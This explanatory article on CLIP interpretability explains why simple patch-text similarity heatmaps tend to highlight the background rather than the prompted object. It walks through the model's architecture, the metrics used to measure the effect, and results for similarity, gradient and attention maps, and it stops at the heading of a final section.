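# Why simple CLIP heatmaps highlight the background instead of the object

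## How does CLIP match an image to a text, and how is a heatmap drawn from the match?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a computer vision model that OpenAI released in 2021. It consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for texts, and it scores how well a whole image matches a text. To see where in the image a high score comes from, people often draw a heatmap by computing a separate score for each small square of the image and colouring the squares from blue (low) to red (high).

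For a photograph of a horse in a field and the prompt "horse", the simplest kind of CLIP heatmap often highlights the field and leaves the horse dark. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, found this pattern of highlighting the background in both of the network types that OpenAI used for CLIP, so it isn't specific to one architecture. The explanation depends on how CLIP computes its score and on one step in drawing the heatmap that CLIP itself never performs.

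### Two encoders and one shared space

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into one vector, and its text encoder turns a text into another. In ViT-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP and the running example here, the image vector has 768 numbers and the text vector has 512, so the two can't be compared directly. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), who introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, solved this with two learned matrices called projections. One maps the image vector to 512 numbers and the other maps the text vector to another 512, which puts both in the same space.

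The text encoder is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models. It keeps a vector for each piece of the text, but only the vector at the end-of-text marker goes on to the projection, so that vector represents the whole text. The image encoder does something similar.

The comparison itself is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between an image vector $u$ and a text vector $v$:

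$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths. If both vectors have length 1, the cosine is their dot product, which is why the recipes below always normalise before multiplying.

The cosine between an image vector and a text vector becomes meaningful only through training. The OpenAI team gathered 400 million images with accompanying texts from the internet. They first trained a network to predict each image's caption word for word, but abandoned this approach because the network learned to recognise the object categories of ImageNet, a standard test collection, three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted only which words occur in the caption. They then switched that baseline to a contrastive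 objective, in which the model only has to pick out which text, as a whole, belongs to which image. This improved efficiency another fourfold.

Training works on batches of $N$ image-text pairs. Write $I_i$ for the normalised vector of image $i$ and $T_j$ for the normalised vector of text $j$. CLIP computes all $N \times N$ cosines and multiplies each by a learned factor $e^{t}$, which gives the table of scores $s_{ij} = e^{t}\,(I_i \cdot T_j)$. The true pairs lie on the diagonal. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

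$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right text given image $i$, and the second is the probability of the right image given text $i$. Training lowers the loss by raising the cosines of the true pairs and lowering those of the wrong ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the loss compares each caption's own image with 32,767 others.

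Because of the factor $e^{t}$, CLIP can classify well even when cosines differ only slightly. The team capped the factor at 100. At that cap, a gap of 0.05 between two cosines, such as 0.25 and 0.20, becomes a gap of 5 between two scores, and after exponentiation the better match gets about 148 times the probability of the worse one.

Once trained, CLIP can sort images into categories that it was never given as labels. The user writes one prompt per category ("A photo of a horse."), and CLIP picks the category whose text vector has the highest cosine with the image vector. The best of the original models classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly this way, without using any of the collection's 1.28 million labelled training images. But as Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, the vectors offer little insight into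 which visual properties drove a decision. This is why people are interested in heatmaps.

### From pixels to one image vector

ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language processing. CLIP follows this design closely, but adds a normalisation step near the input and uses a slightly different initialisation.

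The network cuts the image into square patches and treats them the way a language model treats words. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ yields $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$ (this $N$ is not the batch size above). A 224 by 224 pixel image with 16-pixel patches yields 196 patches, in a grid of 14 by 14. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector, the patch token. The network then adds a second learned vector that depends on the patch's position. Without this second vector, the network would have no record of where in the image a patch sat. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that the position vectors start out with no information about two-dimensional positions, so the network has to learn all spatial relations between patches from scratch.

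To the 196 patch tokens the network adds one more vector, the class token. It corresponds to no part of the image and starts with the same learned values for every picture. All 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers. With $z_{\ell-1}$ for the tokens entering layer $\ell$, each layer computes

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

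LN is a normalisation. MSA is self-attention, which mixes information between tokens. MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. Because of the terms added at the end, each step only adds a correction to a token's existing values.

These equations imply that the class token can get information about the picture only through attention, since no other operation moves information between tokens. After the last layer, CLIP takes only this token, normalises it, projects it to 512 numbers and uses the result as the vector of the whole image. Patch tokens also pick up information from other squares, possibly distant ones, because attention in a vision transformer spans the entire image from the first layer on. The token that began as the top left square keeps its place in the sequence, but nothing in the architecture forces it to still describe that square after 12 layers. We assume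 that it does when we draw its score in the top left corner of a heatmap.

### Queries, keys and values

The attention step needs a closer look, because several explanations of the inverted heatmaps turn on it. Three learned matrices turn each token into three new vectors, its query, its key and its value. Stacking the queries of all tokens into a matrix $Q$, and likewise the keys into $K$ and the values into $V$, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives the rule as

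$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. For a single token the calculation goes like this. Take the dot product of its query with the key of every token, its own included. Divide each result by $\sqrt{d}$. Apply the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1; the list 2, 1, 0, for instance, becomes roughly 0.67, 0.24, 0.09. The token's output is the sum of all tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight. ViT-B/16 runs 12 such calculations side by side in every layer, called heads, each on vectors of length 64, so the divisor is 8.

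A high attention weight between two tokens means that the query of one fits the key of the other. The two tokens need not have similar content, because separate matrices produce queries, keys and values. A token on the horse could in principle draw most of its output from the grass. In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) base their explanation of the inverted maps on this mismatch.

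### CLIP without a vision transformer

OpenAI also trained five CLIP models whose image encoder is a ResNet, an older type of network that uses convolution. It slides small learned filters across the image, so each calculation uses only a neighbourhood of pixels. For a 224-pixel image, the network produces a final 7 by 7 grid of vectors. An ordinary ResNet averages these 49 vectors into one. Radford and colleagues replaced the averaging with attention pooling, a single attention layer whose query depends on the average of the grid. Its output is a weighted sum over the grid cells, with weights set by how well each cell's key matches the query. The averaged vector plays much the same role as a class token, which these models don't have.

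The grid size limits how detailed a heatmap can be. Li and colleagues tested five of the original models and reported the grid sizes below for 224-pixel images. The vector lengths come from Radford and colleagues.

| Model | Image encoder | Grid | Vector length before projection | Vector length after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional, attention pooling | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
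| ResNet-101 | convolutional, attention pooling | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 512 |
| ViT-B/32 | transformer, 12 layers | 7 × 7 | 768 | 512 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer, 12 layers | 14 × 14 | 768 | 512 |
| ViT-L/14 | transformer, 24 layers | 16 × 16 | 1,024 | 768 |

### The similarity map

The simplest heatmap for CLIP is the similarity map, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2022 as the "Image-Text Similarity Map". For ViT-B/16, it is computed as follows.

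1. Feed the image to the encoder and keep the 196 patch tokens that leave the last layer. Set the class token aside.
2. Multiply each patch token by the projection matrix that CLIP normally applies to the class token. This gives 196 vectors of 512 numbers.
3. Normalise each vector to length 1.
4. Take the dot product of each with the normalised text vector for the prompt. This gives 196 cosines.
5. Arrange the cosines in a 14 by 14 grid, in the order of the patches.
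6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolation.
7. Rescale the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

In symbols, let $c$ be the class token as it leaves the last layer, $F$ the matrix of the 196 patch tokens, $f$ the output of the text encoder, and $\phi_i$ and $\phi_t$ the two projections. CLIP's own score and the raw map are

$$s = \frac{c\,\phi_i}{\|c\,\phi_i\|}\cdot\left(\frac{f\phi_t}{\|f\phi_t\|}\right)^{T}, \qquad \hat{M} = \frac{F\phi_i}{\|F\phi_i\|}\cdot\left(\frac{f\phi_t}{\|f\phi_t\|}\right)^{T}$$

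with the normalisation of $F\phi_i$ done row by row. The formulas differ in a single letter, which makes the map look like a natural extension of the score. But CLIP never computes $\hat{M}$. When it scores an image, it throws away the 196 patch tokens that leave the last layer and keeps only the class token. The loss did the same for the whole of training: it contains no term that compares a patch token with a text. The patches do influence the score, since the class token collects their content through attention, but it collects that content from the tokens as they *enter* the last layer. What the last layer then does to the patch tokens themselves has no effect on any score CLIP ever produced.

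The similarity map applies CLIP's comparison to vectors that OpenAI never trained it to compare. Trying this was reasonable, because class activation mapping, an older technique for image classifiers, also draws maps from networks trained only on whole-image labels, and it usually finds the object. In its classic version, the classifier averages its grid of vectors and multiplies the average by a set of class weights. Multiplying each grid cell by the weights first and then averaging gives the same number, so the map is an exact breakdown of the score. By contrast, CLIP's 196 patch cosines needn't average out to the class token's cosine, so the whole image can match "horse" well while the patch cosines follow a different pattern.

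The last two steps, interpolation and rescaling, also affect how a map looks. Interpolation produces smooth outlines from only 196 values, one for each block of 16 by 16 pixels. Rescaling removes all information about the absolute size of the cosines. If they ran only from 0.18 to 0.22, the map would still go from full blue to full red, and so would a map for an object that isn't in the picture. The colours therefore show only how well each patch matches the prompt compared with other patches in the same image.

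Prompt wording can also vary. In 2022, Li and colleagues used the single phrase "a photo of the" with the category name. In their 2023 paper, they inserted each name into 85 sentence templates and averaged the resulting text vectors.

### Maps that use gradients or attention

Two other families of heatmap start from the score CLIP actually computes. Grad-CAM takes the grid of vectors at some layer of the image encoder and uses backpropagation to measure how much the score for a prompt would change if each channel (one coordinate of the vectors) increased slightly at each grid point. It averages these sensitivities over the grid to get one weight per channel, sums the channels with those weights, and keeps the positive part as the heatmap. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional classifiers, and Li and colleagues applied it to CLIP by replacing the classifier's score with the image-text score.

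Attention maps show the softmax weights, and the simplest kind shows how much weight the class token gives each patch in the last layer. Attention rollout instead combines the weights of all layers. Neither uses the text, so the maps for "horse" and "grass" are identical. Chefer and colleagues made the map specific to the prompt by weighting the attention with gradients of the image-text score, which requires a separate backward pass for each prompt.

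## What is an inverted CLIP heatmap, and how common is it?

In an inverted heatmap, the object named in the prompt scores lower than the rest of the picture. The map with the red field and the blue horse is one example, and Li and colleagues found many more in 2022.

The models that produce these maps still recognise objects well from the whole-image score, so a model can correctly identify a horse even when its map highlights the grass. Li and colleagues measured recognition for ViT-B/16 using mean average precision, which reaches 100% if, for every category, each picture that contains it scores higher than each picture that doesn't. ViT-B/16 reached 90.5% on one of their image collections and 80.3% on another.

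Their 2022 paper mentioned in passing a second fault, that maps on finer grids look noisier. In 2023 Li and colleagues separated the two faults and named them "opposite visualization" and "noisy activations". Noisy activations are small bright patches in places unrelated to the prompt, such as one square of sky and another in a corner. A map with these patches can still show the horse brighter than the field on average, and a map can be inverted without having any. *Pattern Recognition* published the 2023 paper in 2025 with the same distinction and the same figures.

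### Mean score contrast

To measure inversion, Li and colleagues proposed the mean score contrast, or mSC. Let $M_p$ be the value of the finished heatmap at pixel $p$, after the rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, and let $G$ be the set of pixels that human annotators marked as the object. For one picture and one prompt, the contrast is

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{p\in G} M_p \;-\; \frac{1}{|\bar{G}|}\sum_{p\in \bar{G}} M_p$$

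where $\bar{G}$ is every pixel outside the object. This is the average heat on the object minus the average heat off it. Li and colleagues average the result over all pictures that contain a category and then over categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The measure runs from −100% to 100%, and a value below zero means that the background is hotter than the object.

A picture of only four patches shows how it works.

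| Patch | Cosine with "horse" | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Grass, left | 0.22 | 1 |
| Grass, right | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| Horse, head | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Horse, body | 0.16 | 0 |

Rescaling subtracts the lowest cosine, 0.16, and divides by the range, 0.06. The horse then averages 0.08 and the grass 0.92, so the contrast is −0.83, or −83%. Before rescaling, the two averages were 0.165 and 0.215, a difference of only 0.05. If the four cosines were ten times closer together, between 0.214 and 0.220, the map would have the same colours and the mSC would still be −83%. Like the colours, the mSC shows whether the object or the background scores higher and how cleanly the map separates them, but not how large the differences in cosine are.

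### Why the usual overlap score misses it

The more familiar way to grade a heatmap is intersection over union, or IoU. Every pixel above a chosen threshold counts as predicted object, and the IoU is the area where the prediction and the true outline overlap, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The mean over pictures and categories is the mIoU. Because the threshold changes the result a lot, Li and colleagues searched for the best one separately for each picture, in steps of 0.01. The search uses the true outline, so the scores are generous, but no model scores poorly just because of a badly chosen threshold.

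In the four-patch picture, a threshold of 0.5 marks the two grass patches and misses the horse, so the IoU is 0. A threshold of 0.1 marks the grass and the horse's head. The prediction and the horse's outline then share one patch and together cover four, so the IoU is 25%. A threshold of 0 marks everything, and the IoU rises to 2 out of 4, or 50%. The best threshold for this inverted map therefore marks the whole picture as horse. A heatmap with the same value everywhere would also get 50%.

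In any picture, marking everything as object gives an IoU equal to the object's share of the area, so best-threshold IoU can't fall below that share. For a thoroughly inverted map, it can't rise above that share either, because raising the threshold removes object pixels first. Best-threshold IoU therefore can't reveal the inversion, which Li and colleagues gave as one reason for introducing mSC.

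### Five models, four image collections

In their 2023 paper, Li and colleagues tested plain similarity maps from five of OpenAI's models on four image collections with outlined objects. VOC 2012 has 1,449 validation pictures and 20 categories. COCO 2017 has 5,000 pictures and 80 categories, often with several objects in one scene. ImageNet-S50 has 752 pictures and 50 categories, with one labelled category per picture. PASCAL Context labels pictures from the VOC series more fully, including regions such as sky and grass.

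The table gives mSC in percent. The last row gives the range of best-threshold mIoU across the five models.

| Model | ImageNet-S50 | VOC 2012 | PASCAL Context | COCO 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −26.50 | −27.88 | −14.02 | −19.17 |
| ResNet-101 | −23.30 | −23.48 | −9.90 | −17.31 |
| ViT-B/32 | −21.86 | −24.06 | −17.68 | −21.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | −18.84 | −19.86 | −16.73 | −23.37 |
| ViT-L/14 | −18.34 | −24.42 | −20.26 | −27.51 |
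| mIoU, lowest to highest | 27.87–28.18 | 17.24–18.06 | 15.62–17.52 | 9.64–10.66 |

All twenty values are negative, from −9.90 to −27.88, with an average of about −21. On a blue-to-red scale, the named object is on average about a fifth of the scale closer to the blue end than everything else.

The PASCAL Context column helps clarify what "background" means here because the dataset includes categories such as grass and sky. When the prompt is "grass", the grass is the object and the horse is part of the background. If CLIP's patches scored high on fields and skies for any prompt, the maps for "grass" and "sky" would be correct and raise the average. All five models are indeed less inverted on PASCAL Context than on VOC, the ResNets by a wide margin, but each model's average is still below zero. The published figures combine object categories with categories like sky and grass, so they can't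 show how the two kinds differ.

The mIoU row looks like what the four-patch example predicts. On ImageNet-S50, the five models differ by 8 points in mSC but only 0.31 points in mIoU. This is probably because the best threshold for most pictures marks all or nearly all of the image, so the mIoU mostly reflects how large the objects are, though this is an inference from the numbers. The mIoU is also higher for pictures with a single main subject (28%) than for COCO's crowded scenes (10%), which fits this explanation. A reader who saw only the mIoU would conclude that the maps are poor, but couldn't tell that they highlight the background instead of the object.

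### What happens when the map is flipped

A poor heatmap could be unrelated to the object's location, or it could locate the object but show it as cold and the background as hot. Li and colleagues tested this by subtracting every map from 1, which swaps hot and cold. They called the result RCLIP, for "Reversed CLIP". It requires no training or changes to the network.

Flipping a heatmap always reverses the sign of mSC without changing its size. If the object averages $a$ and the rest averages $b$, the flipped averages are $1-a$ and $1-b$, and their difference is $-(a-b)$. Flipping doesn't always improve mIoU. Flipped random noise is still random noise and overlaps with the object as badly as before, so a large gain in mIoU would mean that the original map had located the object.

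The gain was large for both types of network. The figures below are best-threshold mIoU in percent, from the 2023 paper.

| Model and map | ImageNet-S50 | VOC 2012 | PASCAL Context | COCO 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original | 28.18 | 17.78 | 16.98 | 10.53 |
| ResNet-50, flipped | 54.45 | 41.17 | 28.48 | 21.87 |
| ViT-B/16, original | 27.87 | 17.36 | 15.76 | 9.74 |
| ViT-B/16, flipped | 48.00 | 37.36 | 33.25 | 26.12 |

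For ViT-B/16 on VOC, inverting the 196 heatmap values for each picture raises the score from 17.36 to 37.36. So CLIP's patch vectors do separate object from background, but comparing them with the text scores the background higher than the object.

Flipping a heatmap should exactly negate its mSC, and for ResNet-50 it does on all four datasets. For ViT-B/16, the flipped values are off by 1 to 2.7 points. On ImageNet-S50, for example, −18.84 becomes 16.14 instead of 18.84. The original and flipped rows probably come from runs with slightly different settings. In the 2022 tables, the ViT-B/16 values match to within 0.01. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

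Flipping a heatmap doesn't make it good. An overlap of 37% is still low, especially with a threshold chosen to fit the correct answer. Noisy bright spots become dark holes, and any map that wasn't inverted becomes inverted.

### Single pictures and different prompts

The appendix of the 2022 paper includes correct maps from ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, with the object in red. An average of −20% could come from a mild inversion in nearly every picture, or from a strong inversion in half of them and a correct map in the other half. So "CLIP heatmaps are inverted" describes the typical map, and you have to look at an individual map to know whether it is inverted.

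Rescaling can also make the inversion look weaker. It sets a single very bright spot to 1 and compresses all other patches into a narrow range near the bottom of the scale, which reduces the contrast between object and background. Noisy spots therefore probably pull some of the measured mSC values towards zero, and the inversion may be more consistent than it appears from the −20% figure.

The prompt, by contrast, makes little difference. Fifteen combinations of model and collection appear in both the 2022 paper, which used a single prompt phrase, and the 2023 paper, which averaged 85 templates. Across these, mSC never changed sign and moved by at most 2.8 points (ViT-L/14 on VOC, from −21.59 to −24.42), so awkward prompt wording is unlikely to cause the inversion. The mIoU moved by less than 0.2 points in all fifteen cases, as expected if it mostly measures object size.

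All these figures come from one research group, but a second group found the same pattern. In *CLIP Tricks You*, Lee and Choi (2026) wanted to speed up systems that outline an object from a description. These systems pass CLIP's patch tokens to a language model, and dropping some of the tokens saves time. The obvious plan is to keep the patches that match the description best.

Lee and Choi tested ViT-L/14 at a higher resolution, which gives 576 patches per image, on RefCOCO, a dataset in which each text describes one particular object. They ranked all 576 patches by similarity to the text vector and looked at where the object's patches fell, counting those that its outline covers by more than half. The object's patches clustered near the bottom of the ranking, an effect Lee and Choi called "visual-text similarity reversal". A ranking needs no rescaling, so a few extreme patches can't distort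 it as they distort mSC, and the result independently supports the earlier one.

Lee and Choi then used the reversal by keeping the patches that match the text *worst*. With two thirds of the tokens removed, the system kept around 90% of its original performance. An existing method that keeps the best-matching patches lost far more. This comparison doesn't test the reversal alone, because Lee and Choi chose some of the patches (half, for a single description) by another rule, which favours patches that contribute strongly to the class token.

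### Are convolutional models inverted too?

The mSC table clearly shows the inversion in ResNets as well as vision transformers. Across the four collections, the two ResNets average −20.2 and the three transformers −21.2. An explanation that relies on a feature unique to vision transformers would therefore not account for the ResNet results.

A newer measurement seems to contradict this. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) introduced a score called Point-in-Box. It uses ImageNet validation pictures with a single annotated object and finds the patch in each picture whose vector has the highest cosine with the vector of the whole image. The score is the percentage of pictures in which that patch lies inside the object's bounding box. CLIP's ResNet scored 53.9 and its vision transformer 39.8.

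The gap between ResNets and transformers was even larger in networks trained in other ways. Ordinary classifiers scored 68.4 with a ResNet and 42.7 with a transformer. DINO, which trains on pictures without labels or captions, scored 71.1 and 45.3. By this test, transformers put their best-matching patch outside the object more often than convolutional networks do, whatever the training.

The conflict is sharpest on ImageNet pictures, which both groups used. On ImageNet-S50, the ResNets average −24.9 on mSC and the transformers −19.7, so the ResNets look *more* inverted there. But the two scores measure different things.

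Point-in-Box compares each patch with the image vector and uses no text. A good image vector for a horse in a field should represent both the horse and the field, so a grass patch that resembles it isn't necessarily an error. It is an error if a grass patch matches the text "horse" better than the horse's own patches do. Lee and Choi made both comparisons for ViT-L/14 and found that the object's patches ranked low against the class token and even lower against the text. They tested only a transformer, so the result may not hold for a ResNet.

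Point-in-Box also uses only the single highest patch, while mSC averages over whole regions. Suppose the horse's head scores 0.22, its body 0.16 and both grass patches 0.21. The highest patch is on the horse, so Point-in-Box counts a success. After rescaling, though, the horse averages 0.5 and the grass 0.83, so the contrast is −33%. If the grass instead scores 0.22 and 0.16 and both horse patches score 0.21, the contrast becomes +33%, but Point-in-Box counts a failure because of one bright patch in the grass. Noisy spots like this greatly lower a model's Point-in-Box score. In 2022 Li and colleagues observed that 7 by 7 maps look smoother than 14 by 14 or 16 by 16 maps, so some of the transformers' deficit may come from spots on a finer grid and have little to do with inversion.

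The most important difference may be the pooling. For convolutional networks, Shi and colleagues define the image vector as the plain average of the grid. That is right for an ordinary ResNet, but CLIP's ResNets use attention pooling, so the 53.9 describes how grid cells relate to an average that CLIP never compares with text. The similarity maps that gave the negative mSC need cells in the same space as the text vector, and in a CLIP ResNet the learned matrices that map cells into that space belong to the attention pooling layer. The cells in the two tests have thus apparently gone through different amounts of processing. A ResNet's grid cells on the horse may well look normal before that layer and match the text badly after it.

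Two smaller problems make the 39.8 hard to interpret. The chance that a random patch lands in the box is about equal to the share of the image the box covers. Depending on that share, a score near 40 could mean that the heatmap systematically misses the object or only that it does no better than chance. The tables don't list this baseline. They also label the same pair of scores "OpenCLIP" in one place and "CLIP" in another, so it is unclear whether the scores come from OpenAI's weights or the open-source reproduction.

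mSC is the more direct evidence about text heatmaps because it is computed on the map that people draw. By this measure, the inversion occurs in both network types. The Point-in-Box gap is a real finding about transformers in general, and it appears in models trained without captions.

### Newer models

OpenAI released its CLIP models in 2021, and other groups have since trained successors with different data and recipes. The mSC tables cover only OpenAI's models, so they can't show whether the successors also produce inverted heatmaps.

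Most numbers for newer models come from segmentation tests, where each patch is labeled with the category whose text vector it matches best. Shi and colleagues ran this test on plain CLIP, MetaCLIP (Meta's version, with openly documented data selection) and EVA-CLIP (a family with an improved training procedure). The table gives mIoU in percent on two of their six benchmarks.

| Model | VOC, ViT-B/16 | VOC, ViT-L/14 | COCO objects, ViT-B/16 | COCO objects, ViT-L/14 |
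|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.0 | 17.1 | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| MetaCLIP | 39.6 | 25.7 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 56.5 | 53.8 | 15.0 | 15.7 |

These scores are low, and CLIP's drop sharply in the larger model. They show that patches and texts match poorly in newer models too, but they don't measure inversion. Segmentation compares different prompts at one patch, whereas a heatmap compares different patches for one prompt. Suppose a horse patch scores 0.17 for "horse" and 0.15 for "sheep", and a grass patch scores 0.22 and 0.20. The "horse" heatmap is inverted because the grass scores higher than the horse, but the horse patch still gets the right label because "horse" scores higher than "sheep" there. So a model with inverted heatmaps can still segment reasonably well, and a low segmentation score doesn't mean that its heatmaps are inverted.

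The same caution applies to SigLIP, a Google model that replaces CLIP's softmax loss with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-text pair. *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports an average of 22.1 for the plain ViT-B version across five segmentation datasets, with individual scores from 11.5 to 48.0. SigLIP also has an attention pooling layer where CLIP has a linear projection. The method for making a similarity map passes each patch token through CLIP's projection, so with SigLIP one must first choose an equivalent step, and different choices may produce different maps from the same model.

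None of these tests covers SigLIP 2, Google's 2025 successor to SigLIP. OpenCLIP's Point-in-Box scores with the uncertain label don't use text, so they can't show whether its heatmaps are inverted.

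## Do gradient and attention heatmaps show the same fault?

Some gradient and attention maps also highlight the field and leave the horse dark, but others don't, even on the same model. If they did so consistently, that would be much stronger evidence that CLIP recognises horses by their fields, because gradient maps are computed from CLIP's score and attention maps from the weights used to compute it. A similarity map uses vectors that CLIP discards, so we may learn little from its inversion about how CLIP scores a picture.

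### Grad-CAM on a CLIP score

Applied to CLIP, Grad-CAM explains the cosine $s$ between image and prompt. Write $A_{jk}$ for the value of channel $k$ at grid point $j$ in the chosen layer. With $N$ grid points, the channel weights and the map are

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_{jk}}, \qquad M_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_{jk}\Big)$$

A gradient heatmap gives each channel one weight for the whole image, the average of its gradient over the grid. This is harmless in a classifier that averages its grid and then applies a single linear layer, because the gradient is the same at every grid point. CLIP pools through attention, so the gradient varies across the grid and its average can be misleading.

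Suppose one channel has the value 3 on a horse patch and −1 on each of three grass patches, with a gradient of 4 on the horse and −2 on each grass patch. Multiplying patch by patch gives 12 for the horse and 2 for each grass patch. Grad-CAM instead multiplies the channel by the average gradient, −0.5, which gives −1.5 for the horse and 0.5 for each grass patch. It then sets negative values to zero, so only the grass is highlighted. Averaging the gradient can therefore invert a map, though this made-up example doesn't show how often that happens in CLIP.

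### Why the last layer gives an empty map

With ordinary classifiers, people usually apply Grad-CAM to the last layer that still has a spatial grid. In CLIP's transformers, this produces a blank map, because the score depends on the patch tokens that enter that layer but not on those that leave it. If $F_j$ is the layer's output for patch $j$, then $\partial s/\partial F_j = 0$ for every patch, so all the weights $\alpha_k$ are zero.

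*gScoreCAM* (Chen, Li and colleagues) therefore used the output of the second-to-last block, which in ViT-B/32 is 50 vectors of 768 numbers. It dropped the class token and arranged the other 49 vectors in a 7 by 7 grid. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did the same with ViT-B/16. CLIP's ResNets don't have the problem, since their attention pooling takes the last convolutional layer's output grid as input.

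*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places to take $A$ from within a single transformer block, including the tokens after the first normalisation, the attention weights and the output of the MLP. In CLIP's last block, the tokens after the first normalisation have a gradient, because the keys and values come from them, but the patch vectors after the attention step have none. Wall and colleagues found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers, and most of them don't fully specify how they adapted it.

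Grad-CAM heatmaps for CLIP depend heavily on implementation details. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes Grad-CAM maps taken from the final MLP layer of the vision encoder. If that is the MLP of the last block, the gradient is zero at every patch, and only the class token has a gradient. An implementation that drops the class token therefore produces a blank map. If the class token is kept in the average, all the weights come from it, and the map is roughly the dot product of each patch's output with the direction that would move the class token closer to the text. The result is close to a similarity map, even though it is computed with gradients.

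The same description also gives two targets for the backward pass, the similarity score and the prompt's probability. The probability depends on the other prompts in the list, so the two targets can give different maps for the same picture.

### Opposite signs on the same model

Li and colleagues (2023) computed the mean score contrast for several of these methods. For comparison, similarity maps from the same two models scored between −14 and −28. Relevance propagation works backwards from the score and divides it among the units of each earlier layer according to their contributions. The bi-modal method is Chefer and colleagues' attention map weighted by gradients. Neither of these two methods applies to a ResNet.

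| Model and method | ImageNet-S50 | VOC 2012 | PASCAL Context | COCO 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM | −11.05 | −14.51 | −14.68 | −18.91 |
| ViT-B/16, relevance propagation | 10.33 | 8.88 | 6.24 | 11.22 |
| ViT-B/16, bi-modal attention | 6.77 | 6.76 | 3.95 | 7.99 |
| ViT-B/16, gScoreCAM | 7.47 | 1.59 | 0.35 | 4.45 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 1.30 | 1.76 | 0.76 | 1.89 |
| ResNet-50, gScoreCAM | 33.80 | 33.69 | 23.27 | 13.32 |

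On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM shows the same fault on all four collections, putting more heat off the object than on it, though the gap is a little smaller than for the similarity map. The other three methods put slightly more heat on the object than off it. That doesn't guarantee a good map, because the similarity map with its values reversed scores better than relevance propagation and the bi-modal method in both mSC and overlap on every collection.

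On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM barely distinguishes object from background, while gScoreCAM has the highest positive values in the table. Both methods build their map as a weighted sum of channels and differ mainly in how they choose the weights. gScoreCAM takes the 300 channels with the largest average gradient. It enlarges each channel's grid to the size of the picture and multiplies the picture by it, so that only the places where the channel is active stay visible. Then it runs CLIP on the masked picture and uses the resulting score as the channel's weight.

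Chen and colleagues examined the channel weights on RN50x16, a larger CLIP ResNet with 3,072 channels in its last grid. A random channel overlapped with the object at an IoU of 0.145 and the best channel at 0.76, so some channels did contain the object's location. The researchers then averaged the channels' overlap scores using each method's weights. Equal weights gave 0.0380, Grad-CAM's weights 0.0390 and gScoreCAM's 0.0936. Grad-CAM's weights were hardly better than equal weights, even after the researchers had discarded the negative ones.

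About 47% of Grad-CAM's weights were negative, and its average map over 4,000 samples was negative everywhere. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so many individual maps were probably almost blank. A blank map contributes zero to mSC, which may be why Grad-CAM's mSC is so close to zero on ResNet-50. However, the weights and average map came from a different ResNet.

Chen and colleagues also drew a box around the hottest region of each heatmap and compared it with the object's true box. On ImageNet-v2, a newer set of 10,000 ImageNet-style pictures, Grad-CAM scored 38.90% and gScoreCAM 56.61%. A blurry blob placed in the centre of every picture, without using a model, scores 52.5%, because most of these pictures have the object in the centre. On COCO, which is harder, Grad-CAM scored 11.59% and gScoreCAM 20.83%.

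gScoreCAM's success doesn't carry over to transformers, a limit that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. On VOC, its maps from ViT-B/16 have a best-threshold mIoU of 11.33, below the 17.36 of the inverted similarity map. Marking the whole picture as object should already earn about 17. A map can fall below that only if no available threshold marks everything, for example because large areas are exactly zero and the search counts only pixels above the threshold. These maps probably have such areas. Their slightly positive mSC is weak evidence that they find the object.

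### Attention maps and the prompt

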